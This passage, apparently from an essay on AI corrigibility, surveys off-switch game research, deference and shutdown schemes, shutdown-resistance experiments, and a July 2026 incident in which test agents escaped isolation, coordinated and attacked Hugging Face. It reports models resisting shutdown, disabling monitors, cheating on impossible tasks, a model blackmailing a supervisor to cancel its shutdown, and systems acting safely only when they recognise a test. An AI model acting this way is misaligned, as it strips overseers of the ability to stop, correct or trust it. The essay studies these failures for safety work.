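The test improved results in the simulations, but Carey found an error that it would miss. Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same. It observes a person choosing the good action repeatedly and predicts her choices perfectly, so it passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown commands forever while calculating that it was doing what she wanted.

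### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine might bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, which works properly only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

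| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person learns nothing about the code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it would gain 2, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern and approve it only on version 2.0. Legacy code then yields 1 on average and modern code 2.5, which raises the overall average to 1.75. The best policy in this game therefore requires the assistant to run code without her approval half the time.

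If the human knows everything the machine knows, there is always a best policy in which the machine defers, and if the machine knows everything she knows, there is always one in which it never defers. Garber and colleagues found, however, that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, letting her see the full version number rather than just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about only one of the two types of code instead of both. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also make it defer less, although a message containing everything it knows makes full deference possible again.

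These results assume that the human is rational, asking her is free, there is only one round, and she and the machine have exactly the same payoffs. The machine therefore still has to have the right goal. Even if it does, and bypassing her raises her average payoff, that payoff may leave out things that people care about. Garber and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes want to accept a lower payoff in exchange for more deference. An advanced system might also know everything relevant that its overseers know, in which case, according to the theory, it has no reason to wait for them. Keeping information from the machine isn't a reliable fix, because Garber and colleagues also found cases where a less informed machine defers less.

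### Rewarding deference directly

If uncertainty doesn't give a machine enough reason to defer, developers could make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant with five separate goals, ranked from highest to lowest priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Higher goals are weighted so much more heavily than lower ones that success at the task can't compensate for failing to wait.

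Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game like that of Garber and colleagues, this assistant always waits, whatever each side knows and however error-prone the human is. The result follows quite directly from the design. The assistant gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, so it has a reason to wait even when it doesn't expect the human to tell it anything useful. The disadvantage is that it asks permission for everything. The model has no penalty for asking, but in practice answering would take up a lot of people's time.

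The assistant still has to be built correctly, though small mistakes are tolerable. Nayebi shows that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most proportional to the errors in the assistant's learned goals and planning. The error in the goals is measured as the largest error in any possible situation. The guarantee is therefore of little use if developers get the goals badly wrong in even one situation they never thought to test.

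Nayebi also extends the proof to many rounds, but the extension holds only if the advantage of behaving safely now exceeds anything the assistant could gain in later rounds by behaving unsafely. Given the ranking of the goals, this requires the assistant to value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. An assistant planning a long project would not meet this condition. A corrigible assistant can also do more harm than good. Nayebi's proof that people benefit from the assistant assumes that the human always stops it when she should expect its action to be worse than shutting down.

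Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to make a machine accept correction even if its developers gave it the wrong goal. The method applies to almost any goal, except one that includes preserving itself for its own sake. It has three steps:

1. Let the machine refuse shutdown commands and other updates to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking them in some other way.
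2. Have the machine predict how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates.
3. Reward each action immediately according to that prediction, whether or not the machine actually refuses updates, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose a machine is trying to reach a target and may receive a shutdown command on the way. It could first make a detour to press a button that blocks such commands. Going straight to the target and refusing shutdown is worth 10 to the machine, and the detour is worth 9. If accepting shutdown earns a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The machine therefore goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the command comes. It has no reason to protect its future rewards because it maximizes only the immediate one, but it can still plan ahead because its predictions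 include long-term consequences.

Unlike the off-switch game, Hudson's method doesn't require the machine to share human goals. But developers must implement the transformation correctly, and the machine must learn the transformed goal. Developers must also ensure that interfering with updates always carries some disadvantage for the machine, because the method doesn't discourage interference that carries none. Even so, the method is closer to Carey's ideal of a safeguard that works when other parts of the system have failed.

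Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions, without retraining them. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat in their reasoning. When their goal was to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time but still tried to cheat on about 92% of the tasks. The method made them accept shutdown but did not improve their original goal, and Hudson warns that a machine could do significant damage before anyone tells it to stop.

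## Would override and deference work in the two failures?

In the two failures from ARCHES, people might see no reason to order a shutdown, or might order it only after the system has become unstoppable. Developers might also give the order when they can no longer reach the system.

### When the order comes too late

The definition of prepotence limits what an override can do:

1. If a system is prepotent, no group of people can stop or reverse its transformation of the Earth, even if everyone in the group wants to.
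2. A shutdown command that halted the transformation would be a way for people to stop it.
3. Therefore, once a prepotent system is in use, no shutdown command can halt the transformation.

People might still manage to switch off the machine, but its effects would continue, much as an epidemic would continue after the laboratory that started it closed.

The conclusion follows from the definition alone, so it does not show how likely anyone is to build such a system. But it does mean that an override has to work earlier. Critch and Krueger nonetheless expect shutdown methods to reduce the risk of Type 1c (unrecognized misalignment) by helping people "regain control". Taken literally, that is impossible after an MPAI deployment event, because nobody can then prevent extinction. But people can regain control by stopping a system that is in use but not yet prepotent, and that would otherwise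 become an MPAI. Critch and Krueger seem to have this period in mind when they write that safe ways to intervene may become very important if AI systems "approach the potential for prepotence".

An off switch could also keep a system from being prepotent at all, so corrigibility is better understood as a way to avoid prepotence than to cope with it. Suppose a system could outproduce all of human industry but always stops, and leaves nothing running, when its operators tell it to. It isn't prepotent, however capable it is, because people can stop it. If a fault later stops the command from working and people have no other way to stop the system, it becomes prepotent without gaining any new ability.

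In a Type 1c event, the developers have recognized that their system is or will become prepotent, so they already expect to lose the ability to stop it. If they wrongly believe that their off switch will always work, they have failed to recognize prepotence, and the event is Type 1b instead. An override can therefore help in a Type 1c event only during testing and in any time between release and prepotence.

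That time may be short. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. Deference could give people more time by making the system wait for an answer before each major step. It might also help a little after override has failed, since people may be able to influence what a prepotent system does without being able to stop it. For example, a system rebuilding the world's energy supply might let people choose where the power plants go, but it could not let them veto every plant, because then they could stop the project and the system would not be prepotent.

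### When nobody sees a reason to stop

The developers in a Type 1c event believe that their system is aligned, so they see no reason to shut it down. Even a perfect off switch may therefore go unused until the harm is obvious, and by then the system may be prepotent.

In Wiener's small-scale example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, then goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have turned the factory off at any point during those six months. Critch and Krueger mention an extreme version, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does, though they don't pursue it.

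Developers could schedule stops in advance, so that they need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. But an inspection during a stop helps only if the inspectors can recognize the problem. Deference might make the problem easier to see, because the system submits its important decisions for approval whether or not anyone suspects a problem. If it asked for permission to change the chemistry of the oceans, for example, the request alone would alarm people. The system wouldn't have to detect its own misalignment, only identify the decision as one it should submit.

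However, the fault that misaligned the system may also have damaged its deference. Carey's machine with the wrong prior ignores human orders because it has ruled out the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose one system in ten has a misaligned goal and one in ten fails to defer. If the faults are independent, one system in a hundred has both. If a single error in training causes both, one in ten has both, and deference stops none of the misaligned systems. The risk of a shared cause is a reason to build and test deference separately from the rest of the system.

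Even a system with a good goal might have a reason to discourage people from intervening. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled and assigns no value to correction. The human veto is then only a risk to the goal, so the system gains, other things being equal, if people become less likely to use it. If the goal is human welfare, the system can't pursue it by killing everyone, but it could make itself indispensable or influence the few people who hold the off switch. Those people might then keep a formal veto that they will never use. A goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives them very little weight. If ten people out of eight billion hold the switch, they make up about one 800-millionth of the population.

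The incentive changes if the system expects people to catch its mistakes, including mistakes in how it pursues a correct goal. That correction is no less valuable when there are few overseers. Clark also acknowledges that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and that people dispute how often AI systems would treat their goals as settled. Under the assumptions of the off-switch game, a system that was really unsure of its goal would prefer to defer. Deference is thus less likely to alert people when the system is confidently wrong than when it has doubts.

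### When the developers cannot reach the system

In a Type 1d event (involuntary deployment), the developers know the danger and want to stop the system. Their order has to reach every running copy, and each copy has to accept that the sender is entitled to give it. Either condition can fail, depending on how the system got out.

After an accidental release, the developers may know which system was released and who is likely to be running it. They can ask those people to shut it down, or send the shutdown command themselves if the new operators allow it. Shutting the system down gets harder with every additional copy.

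Theft is worse for the developers because the thief controls the computer and decides which messages reach the system. A deferential system may then defer to the thief. Critch and Krueger use a definition of corrigibility that refers to a system's creators, but a stolen copy might have no reliable way to tell who its creators are. A thief could also retrain the system, which would be easier if it readily accepts modification. If soldiers seize the laboratory, they may also capture the people whose orders the system is supposed to follow.

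In their discussion of ethics learning (Direction 19), Critch and Krueger suggest that a system might derive its loyalties from the whole history of the people and institutions that helped create it, instead of from a single setting that specifies whom to serve. This defense could make it harder for one delinquent person to redirect the system. But a system that resists new masters might also resist legitimate ones, such as a court-appointed administrator who takes over a bankrupt laboratory and wants to shut the system down.

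Deference is most useful when a running system might arrange its own release, because a deferential system would leave that decision to the developers, who would refuse. Corrigibility alone offers less protection, since a corrigible system could leave the laboratory and still stop when told to. But a system that has already adopted its release as a goal may no longer be deferential.

Override is most likely to work when interactions with users are turning a product into an MPAI. The developers still run the product, and in a Type 1d event they foresee the danger, so they can stop the product if they act before it becomes prepotent. Override is less likely to work if the cause is a war that leaves humanity less able to survive the system's effects. The war might also cut the developers' connection to the system or kill the people who would answer its questions. The system's designers would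 need to decide beforehand what it should do when nobody replies. Stopping is a sensible default for many systems, but not for one that runs a hospital's power supply.

### A system that is unsure where it is running

A system that is uncertain where it is running (Direction 20) would be more cautious, which could help after a theft even if the developers' orders never arrive. Critch and Krueger compare this *self-indication uncertainty* to that of a person who wakes up unsure whether she is still dreaming. The system would only have to take the possibility of theft seriously, not identify a thief. However, its caution would sometimes delay legitimate operators too.

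This kind of uncertainty might also make a system more willing to shut down. Suppose a system would gain 10 by ignoring a shutdown command and finishing its task in the real world, but would lose 100 by ignoring the command in a test, because its developers would then never deploy it. If the system assigns probability *p* to being in a test, its expected gain from resisting is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. This is negative when *p* is above about 9%, so even a fairly small probability of being in a test is enough to make the system comply.

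Critch and Krueger warn, however, that the proposal could undermine safety tests. In this example, a system that learned to recognize tests would comply during them and resist once it was confident that it was in the real world. Its developers would see a perfect safety record and deploy it, which could start a Type 1c event. The proposal therefore helps only while the system is unsure whether it is being tested, and more capable systems may be better at telling.

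### How current models respond to shutdown requests

No experiment has tested these arguments on a prepotent system. Experiments on current models can show whether those models stop when people tell them to, and why some don't.

Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

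When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, these rates fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, its rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat this as strong evidence that shutdown would fail in a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was only one task in one study, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Finally, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down. Explaining the reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

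The DeepMind result suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions. Developers who know about the problem can easily write clearer instructions, but in Type 1c the developers don't know what they need to clarify. The models resisted shutdown during an ordinary assignment, though no one had given them survival as a goal.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing software tasks and noted how a model responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers from a collection called SWE-chat. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital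 signature to confirm that the request came from their trusted operator.

Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. In 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all responses there, the model refused even after confirming the signature. A common explanation was that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix".

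Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without a signature check. In another test, they planted unauthorized shutdown requests in files and data that the models read while working. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
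|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who was asking, those that stopped most reliably for their operators also tended to stop for strangers. This is a small version of the authority problem in Type 1d. Signatures reduced the problem considerably, but they protect against outsiders who can only insert text. The models learned who their trusted operator was from their instructions, and a thief who controlled a stolen model could replace those instructions.

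Two other results bear on Type 1c. When there was no signature check, 77% of the failures were silent: the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An overseer who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them. The benchmark tests were also easy to recognize. Two other AI models scored transcripts from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to be evaluations, and the benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Failures on SWE-chat were neither the most nor the least common, so there is no clear sign that the models behaved well only when a test was obvious.

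Biyani and colleagues did not test whether models would try to prevent a shutdown request, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. There is some evidence that models can do this. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues also gave the models their goals in the instructions, whereas a Type 1c system might have acquired a harmful goal in training.

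### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

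Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment. Deference was supposed to lead agents to warn a human in such cases. According to the explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident*, three agents considered doing so, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

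The agents deferred to one another. They assigned tasks, held off when asked, and allowed vetoes. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. A system can therefore habitually defer without benefiting people, because it defers to the wrong party or leaves too little time for an answer.

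OpenAI had already intervened once. In late June, agents in earlier tests were leaving each other messages on an internal system, and on July 4 they used it so heavily that it went down. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the security flaw involved and erased the messages. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again. The pause worked as an override, but it didn't remove the agents' tendency to look for ways to cheat.

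The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR's findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They also did not examine whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

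The incident most resembles the Type 1d case in which a running system gets out without permission, although these agents' actions were aimed at a better test score, not their own deployment. It also resembles Type 1c in that OpenAI restarted the tests without recognizing what the agents would do. The agents were far from prepotent, since people could still cut off their access. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. It could do so because it still controlled the model, whereas the developers of a stolen system would not have that control.
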